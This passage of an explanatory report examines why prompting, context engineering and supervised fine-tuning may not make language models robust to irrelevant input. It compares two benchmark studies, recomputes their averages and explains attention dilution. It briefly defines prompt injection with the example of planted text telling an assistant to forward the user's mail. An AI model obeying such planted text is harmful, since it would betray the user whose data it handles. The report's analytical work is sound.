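# Why prompting, context engineering and supervised fine-tuning may fail to make language models robust to noisy inputs

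## What is a noisy input, and what would it mean to be robust to one?

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. People give it a question, a document or a list of instructions, and it writes a reply. The text they give it is called the input, or context, and often contains more than the task needs. A noisy input contains what the task needs along with material that neither helps solve it nor changes the correct answer. Each piece of such material is called a distractor.

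A model might be given this word problem: "A baker fills 6 trays with 8 rolls each and sells 30 rolls. The shop next door opened 12 years ago. How many rolls remain?" The answer is 18 with or without the middle sentence, so that sentence is a distractor. If the model uses the 12 in its arithmetic and answers 6 or 30, the noise has caused an error. *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2023) builds a test set this way, with one irrelevant sentence in each school maths problem.

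A model is more robust the less accuracy it loses when distractors appear. Developers commonly try to improve robustness by writing better prompts, controlling what enters the context, or training the model further on noisy examples. Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) report in *Lost in the Noise* that all three methods fail, while other researchers report that some of them work. Comparing these results requires knowing what each group counted as noise and how it measured the loss of accuracy.

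### Kinds of distractor

A random distractor is text unrelated to the question, such as a page on the geology of Iceland placed before the baker problem. Irrelevant chat history is one kind of random distractor. Lee and colleagues placed old conversations from a public collection of chatbot logs before new questions, because real users often bring several unrelated tasks to one conversation.

A hard negative is text that resembles the question in topic or wording but does not help answer it. For the baker problem, it might be "The baker's sister filled 5 trays with 9 rolls each." *The Power of Noise* (Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone who asks for the colour of Napoleon's horse and gets a passage about the colour of Joséphine's. The term comes from training search systems, where engineers collect plausible but wrong passages so that the system learns to rank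 them below the right one. *MUDDLE* (2026) is one of the tests that give such passages to a language model instead.

In the same work, which tested four small models that are now old, passages like the one about Joséphine's horse lowered accuracy, while random documents sometimes raised it by up to 35%. *Long-Context LLMs Meet RAG* (2024) found a similar split in a much larger model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which withstood random passages but lost accuracy when given hard negatives. A claim that a model "handles noise" therefore needs to specify the type of noise.

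Distraction also comes in degrees. Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, measure it by giving a model a question and one irrelevant passage, with the instruction to answer from the passage or to output a fixed refusal if the passage holds no answer. The distracting effect of the passage is then

$$DE = 1 - p(\text{refusal}).$$

The model almost never answers when given a passage that scores near 0, and almost always answers when given one that scores near 1. The researchers acknowledge that a model that already knows the answer may give it from memory, whatever the passage contains, so they use the score only to rank passages for the same question. The scores correlate highly across models, so a passage that distracts one model tends to distract others.

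Some harmless text looks like an instruction. In *The Curse of Helpfulness*, Su, Xu and colleagues (2026) give the examples of editors' notes such as "(revise this paragraph)" and interface leftovers such as "Output as JSON", which turn up in documents that a user wants translated or summarised. They hid three such fragments in the text of each test item, and a model passed only if it did the user's task, obeyed none of the fragments and kept the required format. In *LLMs can be easily Confused by Instructional Distractions*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2025) study cases where the whole text to be processed resembles an instruction. For instance, a model asked to translate a maths question may solve it instead. These cases fit the definition of a distractor a little loosely, because a stray note may need translating along with everything else, and only its apparent command is irrelevant.

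### What does not count as noise

An input can also contain false evidence. Suppose the baker problem said that 30 rolls were sold and a second document said 35. The correct answer would then be in doubt, and ignoring irrelevant sentences would not settle it. Hong, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Why So Gullible?*, treat false evidence as a separate problem, since documents on the right subject can contain wrong information and contradict each other. *Injecting External Knowledge into the Reasoning Process Enhances Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) tests it separately from random noise. Each question comes either with three random passages or with a fluent passage in which the researchers have replaced key names with others of the same type. *NOVA* (2026) also separates "counterfactual" passages from those that are merely useless. Learning to ignore irrelevant text doesn't teach a model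 to ignore a doctored passage, which looks just like a relevant one.

A prompt injection is hostile text that somebody plants in a web page or document to take control of the model that reads it, for example a line telling an assistant to forward the user's mail. Su and colleagues distinguish their leftover notes from such attacks because nobody wrote the notes to mislead a model. An attacker can also keep rewriting the text until it succeeds, so a defence that works on stray notes may still fail against an attack.

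Researchers do not always keep these categories separate. Amiraz and colleagues include passages that offer a wrong answer behind a disclaimer ("The Pyramids may have been built..."), which is a borderline case of false evidence. Lee and colleagues mention faulty tool outputs and incorrect search results when they explain why noise matters, yet they designed the distractors in their test to leave the correct answer unchanged. They had a language model check whether each hard negative they generated altered the question, then whether it gave the answer away, and they discarded 2.7% of their samples.

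### Where the noise comes from

Much of the noise comes from search. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search system fetches documents and the developer's software adds them to the input for the model to use in its answer. Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025), in *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?*, explain that the model gets several passages because no search system reliably ranks the right one first. Passing on the top five or ten makes the right passage more likely to be included, but it also lets in distractors. Over 60% of their test questions had at least one passage in the top ten with a distracting effect above 0.8.

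Better search does not solve this problem, because the irrelevant passages it still returns are more distracting. Amiraz and colleagues found that irrelevant passages near the top of the ranking distract more than those further down, and that adding a second model to re-sort the results makes the irrelevant ones at the top even more distracting. This is probably because a passage has to look a lot like an answer for a good search system to rank it highly by mistake. Better search is still worth having. In the positional-bias experiments, Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, answered about 51% of questions correctly with the weakest search pipeline and about 69% with the strongest.

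Tools are another source of noise. An agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, calling tools such as a file search or a command line and reading what comes back. *In-Model Context Compression with Agentic Soft Tokens for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that tool outputs took up the largest share of the context in runs from real use. Much of this output is clutter. *Reducing Cost of LLM Agents with Trajectory Reduction* (2025) describes coding agents that begin nearly every run by listing all the files in a project, including cache files. In *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026), Park, Yu and colleagues found that agents later used only 27% of the tokens (word fragments) in tool outputs and never used 36% of the outputs. They counted a line as used if the agent later referred to a value in it, such as a file path or a number. This probably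 overstates the waste, since an agent can read a log, rule out a cause and never mention the log again. This study was also about cost, so its figures show how much text goes unused but not how much harm that text does.

Long conversations also accumulate noise, partly from the model's own replies. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) starts from an earlier finding that models do worse on maths problems when the details arrive over several turns. Deleting the model's previous replies recovered part of the lost accuracy. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) replaced earlier replies with neutral text in 2,973 conversations and found a much smaller average gain, 0.027 on a normalised scale, with effects that varied by model and task. Some old replies are merely irrelevant, but others contain details the model invented, which are false evidence rather than pure noise.

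### What the remedies change

Prompting changes the instructions without removing the distractors from the input or changing the model. A developer might reword the request, add worked examples, rearrange the layout or tell the model to ignore anything irrelevant.

Context engineering changes the input by choosing, rewriting, storing and removing the information that a model gets. Examples include trimming a log file and keeping running notes. An automated procedure often does this work and may itself rely on a language model.

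Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) changes the model's weights, the numbers inside it that determine what it writes. Developers show the model inputs paired with target answers and adjust the weights so that it reproduces those answers more closely. To try to make the model robust to noise, they add distractors to the inputs but keep the target answers correct.

Reinforcement learning (RL) also changes the weights, but the model produces its own answers during training. A scoring rule grades them, and training shifts the model towards higher-scoring answers. With an outcome reward, the score depends only on the final answer, not on the reasoning that led to it. RL matters here as the main alternative to SFT, though it is not one of the three remedies in dispute.

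### Measuring the loss

Testers ask a model the same questions twice, without distractors and with them. The first score is its clean accuracy and the second its noisy accuracy. The absolute drop is the difference between the two in percentage points. The relative drop divides that difference by clean accuracy:

$$\text{relative drop} = \frac{\text{clean} - \text{noisy}}{\text{clean}}.$$

Shi and colleagues report one minus this figure, which is noisy accuracy divided by clean accuracy, and call it "normalized accuracy". They also use a stricter measure, in which a model gets credit for a problem only if it solves every noisy version.

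Here are two invented models, with a third row for model A after some repair.

| | Clean | Noisy | Absolute drop | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 60 | 30 points | 33% |
| Model B | 70 | 63 | 7 points | 10% |
| Model A, repaired | 96 | 66 | 30 points | 31% |

Model A is more accurate than B on clean questions but much less robust. The repair raises A's clean and noisy accuracy by six points each. A now has the highest noisy accuracy in the table, and someone choosing a model for messy documents could sensibly prefer it to B. But distractors still lower its accuracy by 30 points, so the repair made A better at the task without making it less sensitive to noise. The relative drop fell slightly only because the clean score rose.

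We can see this only by measuring both clean and noisy accuracy before and after a repair. The drop from clean to noisy accuracy can also mislead on its own. If a repair lowered A's clean accuracy to 60 and left its noisy accuracy at 60, the drop would disappear without any improvement in accuracy.

Averaging adds a further complication, because most studies combine scores from several tests. The arithmetic mean adds the scores and divides by their number. The harmonic mean divides the number of scores by the sum of their reciprocals:

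$$H = \frac{n}{1/x_1 + 1/x_2 + \dots + 1/x_n}.$$

One near-zero score sharply lowers the harmonic mean because the reciprocal of a very small number is very large. Suppose a model scores 80, 80, 80 and 20 on four clean tests. Its arithmetic mean is 65 and its harmonic mean is about 46. If noise cuts the lowest score from 20 to 2, the arithmetic mean falls to 60.5, a relative drop of 7%, and the harmonic mean falls to about 7, a drop of 84%. If noise instead took the same 18 points off one of the 80s, the arithmetic mean would again be 60.5, but the harmonic mean would fall by only 4%.

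*How not to Lie with a Benchmark* (2021) nevertheless argues that the harmonic mean is the proper average for rates and rightly penalises uneven performance. Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues (2025) chose it for *BIG-Bench Extra Hard*, a test of 23 reasoning tasks, because they wanted to reward models that are competent at every task. The formula doesn't work if any score is zero, so they add 1 to every score first. The choice of average affects rankings. DeepSeek R1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, beat every general-purpose model on their plain average over questions but fell below two of them on the harmonic mean, because it scored at or near zero on a few tasks.

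Lee and colleagues also use the harmonic mean to average eleven sets of scores. A large percentage drop in their averages may mean that noise lowered a model's scores everywhere, or that one score already close to zero moved closer. Readers need the separate scores to know which happened.

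## What happened when the remedies were tested side by side?

Lee and colleagues tested prompting, context engineering and SFT on the same noisy questions and concluded that none of them made language models robust. Six months later, *GSM-Noise* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reported that prompting and SFT both raised accuracy on noisy maths problems. The two groups' prompting results are more similar than their conclusions suggest. Their SFT results conflict, but the groups trained different kinds of model to do different things.

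### How NoisyBench works

Lee and colleagues built NoisyBench from eleven existing tests. In three of them (SealQA, MultihopRAG and Musique), a model answers factual questions from documents. Three more test reasoning: a small version of BIG-Bench Extra Hard, the 2025 AIME mathematics contest, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions with four options each. Another three test alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Two of these check for signs of a survival instinct or self-awareness, and the third, BBQ, checks for social prejudice. In one BBQ item, a lawyer and a bartender talk about their careers, and the model should answer that there is no way to tell which of them did very well in high school. The last two tests come from TauBench, where a model uses tools to serve the customers of a shop or an airline.

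A model gets each of 2,766 questions in four settings: alone, after random documents, after old chats, and after a hard negative. The document tests already had hard negatives, and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote them for the other tests. In every test except AIME, most distractors are longer than 12,000 tokens, or roughly 9,000 English words, while the question that follows may be only a sentence or two.

On most of the tests, the score is the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds. TauBench is stricter, because its score is the chance that every attempt succeeds. If attempts are independent, a model that completes a task 40% of the time completes it four times in a row only 2.6% of the time. TauBench scores can therefore fall close to zero, and scores that low largely determine a harmonic mean.

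Seven models took the test, all of them reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. They were Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, the full DeepSeek R1, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and three smaller open models. Every model's average fell in every noisy setting. The smallest drop in the harmonic mean was 7.6%, for Gemini 2.5 Flash with random documents. The largest was 80.6%, for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B with hard negatives. (The number in such names is the count of weights in billions.)

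The 80.6% figure, which became the "up to 80%" of the abstract, depends heavily on one score. In the retail half of TauBench, the model fell from 10.2 to 0.8. The noisy average is a harmonic mean, and that 0.8 supplies over 70% of its sum of reciprocals. The arithmetic mean of the same eleven scores falls from 48.5 to 26.8, a drop of 45%. Using the arithmetic mean also shrinks the model's drop with random documents from 64% to 25%. Gemini 2.5 Pro has no scores near zero, so the choice of average matters less, and its drop with hard negatives changes from 38% to 29%. By the arithmetic mean, long distractors still did serious damage, but in the worst case the drop was about half the headline figure.

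### The prompt and the training set

Lee and colleagues then tried to repair the three models that were small enough for them to train: Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B.

For prompting, they used Corpus-in-Context, a format designed to help a model find and use passages in a large collection placed in its input. This suits a collection that contains the answer, but in most of NoisyBench the added text contains nothing useful. One failure they print suggests how the format might backfire. The question was whether wealthy or poor people are incompetent, and the right answer was "not known". The model went through the random documents one by one looking for incompetence, found a politician accused of it in a book, and answered "poor people". They do not print the prompt, so readers cannot tell whether they warned the model that the documents might be useless.

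For SFT, the researchers built a training set called NoisyInstruct from questions and answers that Nvidia released for training language models. The questions cover maths, coding, science, conversation, safety and several languages. A question can come alone, with a distractor, with a hint, or with both. A hint is an encyclopedia-style text that gives relevant background without stating the answer. The random documents and hard negatives came from different material than those in NoisyBench, and the researchers checked that the training data contained no test questions. They made versions ranging from 4,500 to 4.5 million examples but do not state which they used.

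The SFT inputs contained distractors and a reference, which is information that helps answer the question. The target output was the answer plus the reference, so the models had to learn to identify the useful information as well as answer correctly. Training lasted one epoch (one pass through the data) at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$. The learning rate scales each update to the weights.

### What prompting and SFT did

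The table below gives the relative change in each model's average score after each remedy, compared with the same model under the same noise without the remedy. Lee and colleagues report the harmonic mean figures, and the arithmetic mean figures are calculated from the separate scores in their paper.

| Model | Distractor | Prompting, harmonic | Prompting, arithmetic | SFT, harmonic | SFT, arithmetic |
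|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Random documents | −2.7% | 0.0% | −40.6% | −31.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | Old chats | −6.2% | −0.4% | −37.5% | −39.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | Hard negatives | +2.0% | +3.4% | −32.2% | −26.8% |
| DeepSeek 8B | Random documents | +3.4% | +9.7% | −23.3% | +14.2% |
| DeepSeek 8B | Old chats | −27.4% | −8.6% | −24.3% | −30.0% |
| DeepSeek 8B | Hard negatives | +128.0% | +23.8% | +133.3% | +29.4% |
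| Qwen3-30B | Random documents | +0.1% | +0.5% | −29.4% | −27.9% |
| Qwen3-30B | Old chats | −1.6% | +0.7% | −30.0% | −27.2% |
| Qwen3-30B | Hard negatives | +1.6% | +1.2% | −33.7% | −32.9% |

The choice of average hardly matters for the two Qwen models. Prompting barely changed their scores. SFT lowered their scores in all 66 comparisons, covering eleven tests and three kinds of noise for each model, and reduced their arithmetic mean by between a quarter and two-fifths.

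SFT had a more mixed effect on the DeepSeek model. With random documents, it raised the model's arithmetic mean from 36.2 to 41.3 but cut its harmonic mean from 11.6 to 8.9. Five scores rose, including GPQA from 17.4 to 37.8 and BBQ from 52.6 to 74.0. Four fell, with the largest drop on MultihopRAG, from 71.0 to 48.0. The harmonic mean fell because the retail score went from 1.7 to 1.1. If that score had stayed at 1.7, the harmonic mean would have risen to 12.1.

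The two very large harmonic-mean gains in the table also came from the same retail score. With hard negatives, that score rose from 0.8 to 3.5 after prompting and to 3.9 after SFT. If it had stayed at 0.8, both harmonic means would have remained at about 6.3. The arithmetic means rose by 24% and 29%, but most of that came from the survival-instinct and self-awareness tests, where the model's scores rose by 32 to 40 points. On Musique, its score fell from 8.1 to 7.1 after SFT.

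Lee and colleagues report an incorrect harmonic mean of 55.5 for their preferred RL method on Qwen3-4B with random documents. A harmonic mean cannot exceed the arithmetic mean, which is 51.0 for the same scores. The correct harmonic mean is 44.6, which reduces the reported gain from 55% to 25%.

These corrections leave a narrower finding than "prompting and SFT fail". One prompt made little difference to two models and had mixed effects on a third. One SFT recipe badly damaged two models and had mixed effects on the third. (Three context-engineering methods brought little benefit either.)

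The results for prompting and SFT include no clean scores, so they measure noisy accuracy rather than robustness. If SFT also cut Qwen3-4B's clean accuracy by a third, it made the model worse overall but no easier to distract. Lee and colleagues attribute the drop to catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities during further training, which would predict such a general decline. They could have checked this by testing the trained models on clean questions, but they describe such a test only for their RL method.

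An example of an SFT failure in the paper fits the idea of a general decline. The question mentions a Polish and a Thai student, one of whom has controlling parents, without saying which. The fine-tuned model correctly judged that the documents before the question were probably irrelevant, but then misread the question as saying that the Thai student had controlling parents. This is only one example, but the distracting documents don't seem to have caused the error.

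### Other problems with the evidence

The untreated Qwen models score differently in the main NoisyBench results and the comparison of remedies, while the DeepSeek scores match. On AIME with random documents, Qwen3-4B gets 60.0 in the main results but 18.7 in the comparison. On MultihopRAG with hard negatives, Qwen3-30B gets 28.0 in one and 61.0 in the other. Lee and colleagues do not explain these gaps, but they may have used different versions of the Qwen models or different settings. For Qwen3-4B, SFT would look even worse against the higher baseline.

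The SFT models also trained only on inputs shorter than most of those in the test, because the software cut training examples at 8,192 tokens. This may have removed part of the text from longer examples. The length limit can't fully explain the damage, because the RL runs limited inputs to 4,096 tokens and mostly improved the models.

Some scores are lower than guessing would produce. GPQA has four options, so a guesser gets 25% right with one attempt. Lee and colleagues write that they allow eight attempts where a test does not set its own number, and eight guesses would include a right one about 90% of the time. Yet Qwen3-4B scored 22.5 on GPQA with random documents and 10.8 after SFT. Random text is unlikely to steer a model systematically towards wrong options, so it seems more likely that many runs ended without a usable answer. The researchers also remark that models seem to lose track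 of the question while reading long distractors. Bad formatting is a less likely cause, because Gemini 2.5 Pro rechecked every answer that the software marked wrong. Without a count of missing answers, we can't tell how often a model picked a wrong option and how often it picked none.

Another doubt is that some of the hard negatives look more like false evidence than noise. One BBQ question asks whether Noor or Miguel "strictly obeys their husband", and the right answer is that there is not enough information. In the failure the researchers print, the model reasons from a distractor story in which Noor listens to her husband and accepts his view. Someone who took the story to be about the same Noor could reasonably treat it as evidence. In another printed example, the model recites an instruction that "each document advocates for one specific option", which would encourage it to choose a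 side.

The researchers' quality checks may have missed such cases. The checking prompts they print define a distractor as an "incorrect option", like a wrong answer in a multiple-choice test, and include a check of whether it is the same type as the right answer, for example a date if the answer is a date. That check makes little sense for a long document, so the low rejection rate of 2.7% is weak evidence that the documents left the answers unchanged.

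Lee and colleagues also claim that random text alone is enough to make models misaligned, citing drops in BBQ scores from 94.0 to 60.5 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 93.0 to 33.7 for DeepSeek R1. But both low scores come from the hard-negative setting. The two models scored 90.0 and 87.0 with random documents, and 84.0 and 85.0 with old chats. The survival-instinct test supports the claim better, since old chats cut Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 84.4 to 53.7. However, random documents raised the same model's refusal rate from 38% to 49% on harmful requests worded to get around its safety training.

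The machine-learning conference ICLR lists the work under a new subtitle, *How Test-Time Reasoning Fails with Contextual Distractors*. In the ICLR abstract, Lee and colleagues repeat without correction the 80% figure and the claim that prompting, context engineering and supervised fine-tuning fail.

### GSM-Noise: rewriting the problem first

Zhang and colleagues turned 220 short school maths problems into templates in which the names and numbers could be changed, then generated ten problems from each. They altered these problems in four ways: adding irrelevant sentences, introducing grammar mistakes, scattering symbols such as # and @ among the letters, and shuffling the sentences. Only the irrelevant sentences are distractors, since the other changes damage text that the model needs.

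The noise comes in five levels. Level 5 adds every available irrelevant sentence, three to six per problem. Each sentence has an 80% chance of a grammar mistake, and about 2% of characters have stray symbols beside them.

Their remedy is to prompt the model to rewrite the problem before solving it, by removing irrelevant information, correcting the grammar, deleting the symbols and putting the facts in a logical order. Ordinary step-by-step reasoning skips this cleanup and works directly on the noisy problem. The idea comes from information theory, where a noisy message has high entropy, which means it is hard to predict.

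One of their examples describes a bumper-car rink with 92 cars, of which 18 are pink, 12 orange and 48 red, and asks how many are green. The problem also mentions that 11 gray cars will arrive next week, which doesn't affect the answer, 14. Without rewriting, the small model Qwen2.5-3B added the gray cars to the total and answered 2. After SFT, it left them out of its rewritten problem and answered 14. After further training with RL, it kept them in the rewritten problem but ignored them in the calculation, and again answered 14.

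#### The prompting results

The researchers compared the rewriting prompt with an ordinary prompt that asks the model to reason step by step. They tested both on fourteen models from Meta, Alibaba, OpenAI and Anthropic, ranging from LLaMA 3.2 1B to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, all of which are now old.

Zhang and colleagues report in their abstract that prompting gives a benefit of 2–12%. The results in their paper range from a loss of 5.9 percentage points to a gain of 11.1, depending on the model and noise level. The largest gain was for Qwen2.5-72B at Level 4, where the model scored 70.7% with the ordinary prompt. It scored 81.4% with the same prompt at Level 5, which is supposed to be harder, so a bad run at Level 4 probably accounts for much of the gain. The test set has 440 problems, so chance alone can move a score in that range by about four points either way.

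Across all fourteen models, the rewriting prompt raised scores at Level 5 by an average of 1.7 points, helping twelve models and hurting two. On clean problems, the average score fell by 0.1 points. In a second experiment with one worked example in each prompt, the average gains were 2.3 points at Level 5 and 0.7 on clean problems. The benefit is small, but it appears mainly on noisy problems, as it should if the prompt makes models more robust.

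Zhang and colleagues also tried the prompt on 150 factual questions. It lowered Claude 3.5's accuracy by between 3 and 10 points at every level, but helped most of the larger open models. LLaMA 3.1 70B rose from 52.5% to 74.2% on clean questions and from 33.3% to 43.3% at Level 5. The prompt made this model more accurate but also more sensitive to noise, as its drop in accuracy from clean to Level 5 questions grew from 19 to 31 points.

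#### The SFT results

For SFT, the researchers used the reasoning model QwQ-32B to generate several rewritten problems and solutions for each noisy problem, and discarded those with wrong final answers. They trained six smaller models to reproduce the rest, using five passes through the data and a learning rate of $10^{-7}$, a hundredth of the rate that Lee and colleagues used. They then trained the models further with RL, using an outcome reward.

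| Model | Level 5, untreated | After SFT | After SFT and RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.2 1B | 1.4% | 9.1% | 13.0% |
| LLaMA 3.2 3B | 12.5% | 34.8% | 48.4% |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 14.3% | 36.6% | 45.4% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 20.2% | 24.3% | 23.4% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 33.6% | 41.1% | 45.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 56.1% | 60.5% | 65.2% |

SFT improved every model by 4 to 22 percentage points. With RL added, the models gained 3 to 36 points over their untreated versions. The abstract's ranges (4–13% and 3–25%) match neither these differences nor the relative gains, which reach several hundred per cent for the weakest model.

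As a control, the researchers trained two models on the noisy problems without the rewriting step. LLaMA 3.2 3B's accuracy rose from 12.5% untreated to 30.0% with this plain SFT and 34.8% with rewriting, so plain SFT produced most of the gain. Qwen2.5 3B improved only from 33.6% to 35.2% with plain SFT, but reached 41.1% with rewriting. The rewriting step added about five points for LLaMA and six for Qwen.

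A control with SFT on clean problems would have shown how much the models gained just from practising school maths. The study lacks one, but it does contain clean scores for LLaMA 3.2 3B, along with scores on problems whose only noise is irrelevant sentences. These allow a direct look at distraction:

| LLaMA 3.2 3B | Clean | All irrelevant sentences added | Absolute drop | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
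| Untreated | 23.0% | 15.5% | 7.4 points | 32% |
| Rewriting prompt | 24.8% | 19.5% | 5.3 points | 21% |
| SFT | 49.5% | 42.9% | 6.6 points | 13% |
| SFT and RL | 55.4% | 47.3% | 8.1 points | 15% |

SFT raised accuracy by 27.4 points on noisy inputs and 26.6 points on clean ones. Nearly all of the gain therefore came from the model getting better at the task itself, and the gap between clean and noisy accuracy hardly changed. As a share of clean accuracy, the gap fell from 32% to 13%, but mainly because clean accuracy more than doubled.

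The first two rows need caution. The paper gives this model the same scores, to two decimal places, for grammar mistakes and irrelevant sentences at the first three noise rates, with both prompts. That is very unlikely to happen by chance, so one set may contain copied figures. The rows here use the highest noise rate, where the scores differ.

The low starting scores are also odd. Untreated LLaMA 3.1 8B scored only 18.9% on the clean problems, lower than the 3B model, even though these are school problems. The instructions required the final answer in a particular kind of box. If the LLaMA models often failed to box their answers, SFT could have raised their scores just by teaching them the format. This would also explain why they gained so much more than the Qwen models of similar size, but Zhang and colleagues do not report how many answers were marked wrong for this reason.

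The training and test problems may also have been too similar. The researchers divided their 2,200 problems into training, validation and test sets in a ratio of 7:1:2, but they do not say whether they kept all ten problems from a template in the same set. If they divided the problems randomly, nearly every test problem would have the same story and the same short list of irrelevant sentences as some of the training problems. A model could then learn that a certain sentence about gray cars never matters, without learning to recognise irrelevant material in general.

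After SFT, LLaMA 3.2 3B was also tested on GSM8K, the collection of school problems behind the templates, where it scored 71.7% with rewriting and 70.3% without. On GPQA, where guessing gets 25%, it scored 28.3% with rewriting and 20.7% without. These tests had no added noise and did not include the untreated model, so they don't show whether the training made the model more robust on other material.

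Zhang and colleagues support their entropy explanation by measuring perplexity, which is low when a language model can easily predict a text. For LLaMA 3.2 3B, rewriting the problems after SFT reduced perplexity from 67 to 10. But deleting the stray symbols would lower perplexity even if every irrelevant sentence remained. The RL-trained models also solved more problems than the SFT models at this size, although the RL-trained models' rewrites had higher perplexity. Cleaner text may help, but perplexity doesn't track how well a model solves problems that contain distractors.

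### Why the two studies disagree

The two groups' results on prompting barely conflict. Across the nine combinations of model and noise in NoisyBench, the prompt that Lee and colleagues used raised the arithmetic mean by an average of 1.0 point. The rewriting prompt of Zhang and colleagues gained 1.7 points at Level 5. The two numbers are close partly by luck, because the prompts, models and tests all differ. Still, both groups found small average effects that varied from model to model, which one group called a failure and the other a consistent gain.

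The SFT results are much further apart. The Qwen3 models lost between 27% and 40% of their arithmetic mean in NoisyBench, while all six models gained in GSM-Noise. The designs differ in almost every respect:

| | Lee and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks tested | Document questions, reasoning, alignment, tool use | School maths |
| Noise | Random documents, old chats, hard negatives | Irrelevant sentences, grammar mistakes, symbols, shuffled order |
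| Added text | Mostly over 12,000 tokens | Three to six sentences at Level 5 |
| Models fine-tuned | Three reasoning models | Six smaller models that are not reasoning models |
| SFT target | Answer and helpful reference | Rewritten problem, reasoning and answer |
| Learning rate and passes | $10^{-5}$, one pass | $10^{-7}$, five passes |
| Training and test questions | From different sources | From the same 220 templates |

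The choice of models may matter most. A reasoning model has already been trained extensively to work through problems, and SFT on new targets can disturb what it learned. The small models in GSM-Noise had more to gain, since a stronger model was teaching them to solve the same type of problem they were tested on. Zhang and colleagues also tested two reasoning models without fine-tuning them, and these hardly needed a remedy. QwQ-32B scored 84.6% on clean problems and 85.7% at Level 5, and OpenAI's o3-mini lost only 2.5 points. In NoisyBench, every reasoning model lost accuracy. A few stray sentences in a maths problem are evidently a much easier test than thousands of words of documents or chat.

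The models also learned different responses to noise. In GSM-Noise, the cleaned-up problem comes first, so the model can use it from the start of its calculations. Lee and colleagues also asked for a helpful reference, but do not state where it appeared in the SFT target. In the one example they print from their RL-trained model, the reference comes after the solution. If the SFT targets had the same order, the reference came too late to guide the reasoning.

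If the description of the set-up is exact, their SFT inputs also always contained useful information, whereas most of NoisyBench offers nothing useful apart from the question. A model that has learned to produce a reference every time might look for one in random documents instead of ignoring them. Neither group trained the same model on both kinds of target, so the effect of the target cannot be separated from the effects of the model, the learning rate and the length of the noise.

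## Why does irrelevant text affect the answer at all?

Both groups found that models lose accuracy even when the added text has nothing to do with the question. A person can skip an irrelevant page, but a language model processes every token in its input and has to separate the useful tokens from the useless ones as it does so. This separation depends mostly on a mechanism called attention.

### How attention works

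A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, components called attention heads move information between tokens. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta that appears in several experiments below, has 32 layers with 32 heads each.

To update a token, a head compares it with itself and with every earlier token, and gives each of them a score. How it scores them depends on what the head learned in training. A function called softmax then turns the scores into weights:

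$$w_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

Here $s_i$ is the score of token $i$ and $w_i$ is its weight. The weights are all positive and add up to 1. The head gathers information from the tokens in proportion to their weights and adds the result to the vector of the token it is updating.

The model predicts the next word from the vector at the last position of the input. A distractor can therefore affect the answer by adding its own information to that vector or by taking attention weight away from the tokens that the task needs.

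### The dilution argument

Suppose that one token holds the information the task needs, and that $N$ distractor tokens all have the same lower score. If the relevant token scores $s$ above them, its weight is

$$w = \frac{e^s}{e^s + N}.$$

With a lead of 5, the relevant token gets most of the weight among 100 distractor tokens but almost none among 12,000, a length that most NoisyBench distractors exceed:

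| Lead of the relevant token | Weight with 100 distractor tokens | Weight with 12,000 distractor tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.012 |
| 8 | 0.97 | 0.20 |
| 11.6 | 0.999 | 0.90 |

Distractor tokens don't all score the same, and the exponential gives the high-scoring ones far more weight. Since $e^5$ is about 148, a distractor token that scores as high as the relevant one gets as much weight as 148 ordinary ones that score 5 lower. Hard negatives probably contain more such tokens than random text does, which would help explain why one similar passage can do more damage than a long unrelated one.

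Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of this result in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, where the distractors' scores vary at random. If the relevant token's score lead stays fixed as the number of distractors grows, its attention weight shrinks towards zero. They conclude that attention "guarantees susceptibility to irrelevant or misleading context". They add that later layers cannot easily filter out a distractor, because the vectors those layers receive already contain its information.

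The proof supports a weaker conclusion than that, because it also shows that the weight holds steady if the lead grows with the logarithm of $N$. Going from 12,000 distractor tokens to 1.2 million requires a lead only 4.6 higher, and the proof doesn't rule out a model learning leads of that size. Softmax gives every distractor some weight, but a small weight need not change the answer, because the model still writes the right word as long as that word scores higher than the alternatives. A model also has many heads in many layers, so a later layer could use the question again to correct an earlier layer's mistake.

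Mohsin and colleagues themselves recommend training that penalises attention to irrelevant passages, and say that it reduces distraction but takes a lot of computation. If so, the architecture alone doesn't determine how much irrelevant text distracts a model.

It is less clear how far later layers correct earlier ones. Yu and Zhang (2026), in *TestHallVQA*, argue that contamination builds up instead. They study models that read images as well as text, and define the purity of a token's vector as the share of it that comes from relevant material. In their approximate derivation, every layer multiplies purity by a factor $\eta$ slightly below 1, so after $L$ layers it has fallen to $\eta^L$. Over 32 layers, purity would fall to 0.72 if $\eta$ were 0.99, and to 0.19 if it were 0.95. But by applying the same loss at every layer, the derivation assumes that no layer ever removes contamination,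 which is the point in dispute. Yu and Zhang call their evidence preliminary.

The mathematics can't settle whether dilution causes the errors. For that, researchers have to look inside working models and change them.

### Models favour words they have just seen

A model's last layer gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities. In *Llama See, Llama Do*, Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found that models raise the logit of any token that has already appeared in the input, even if the token is irrelevant to the question. They call this contextual entrainment.

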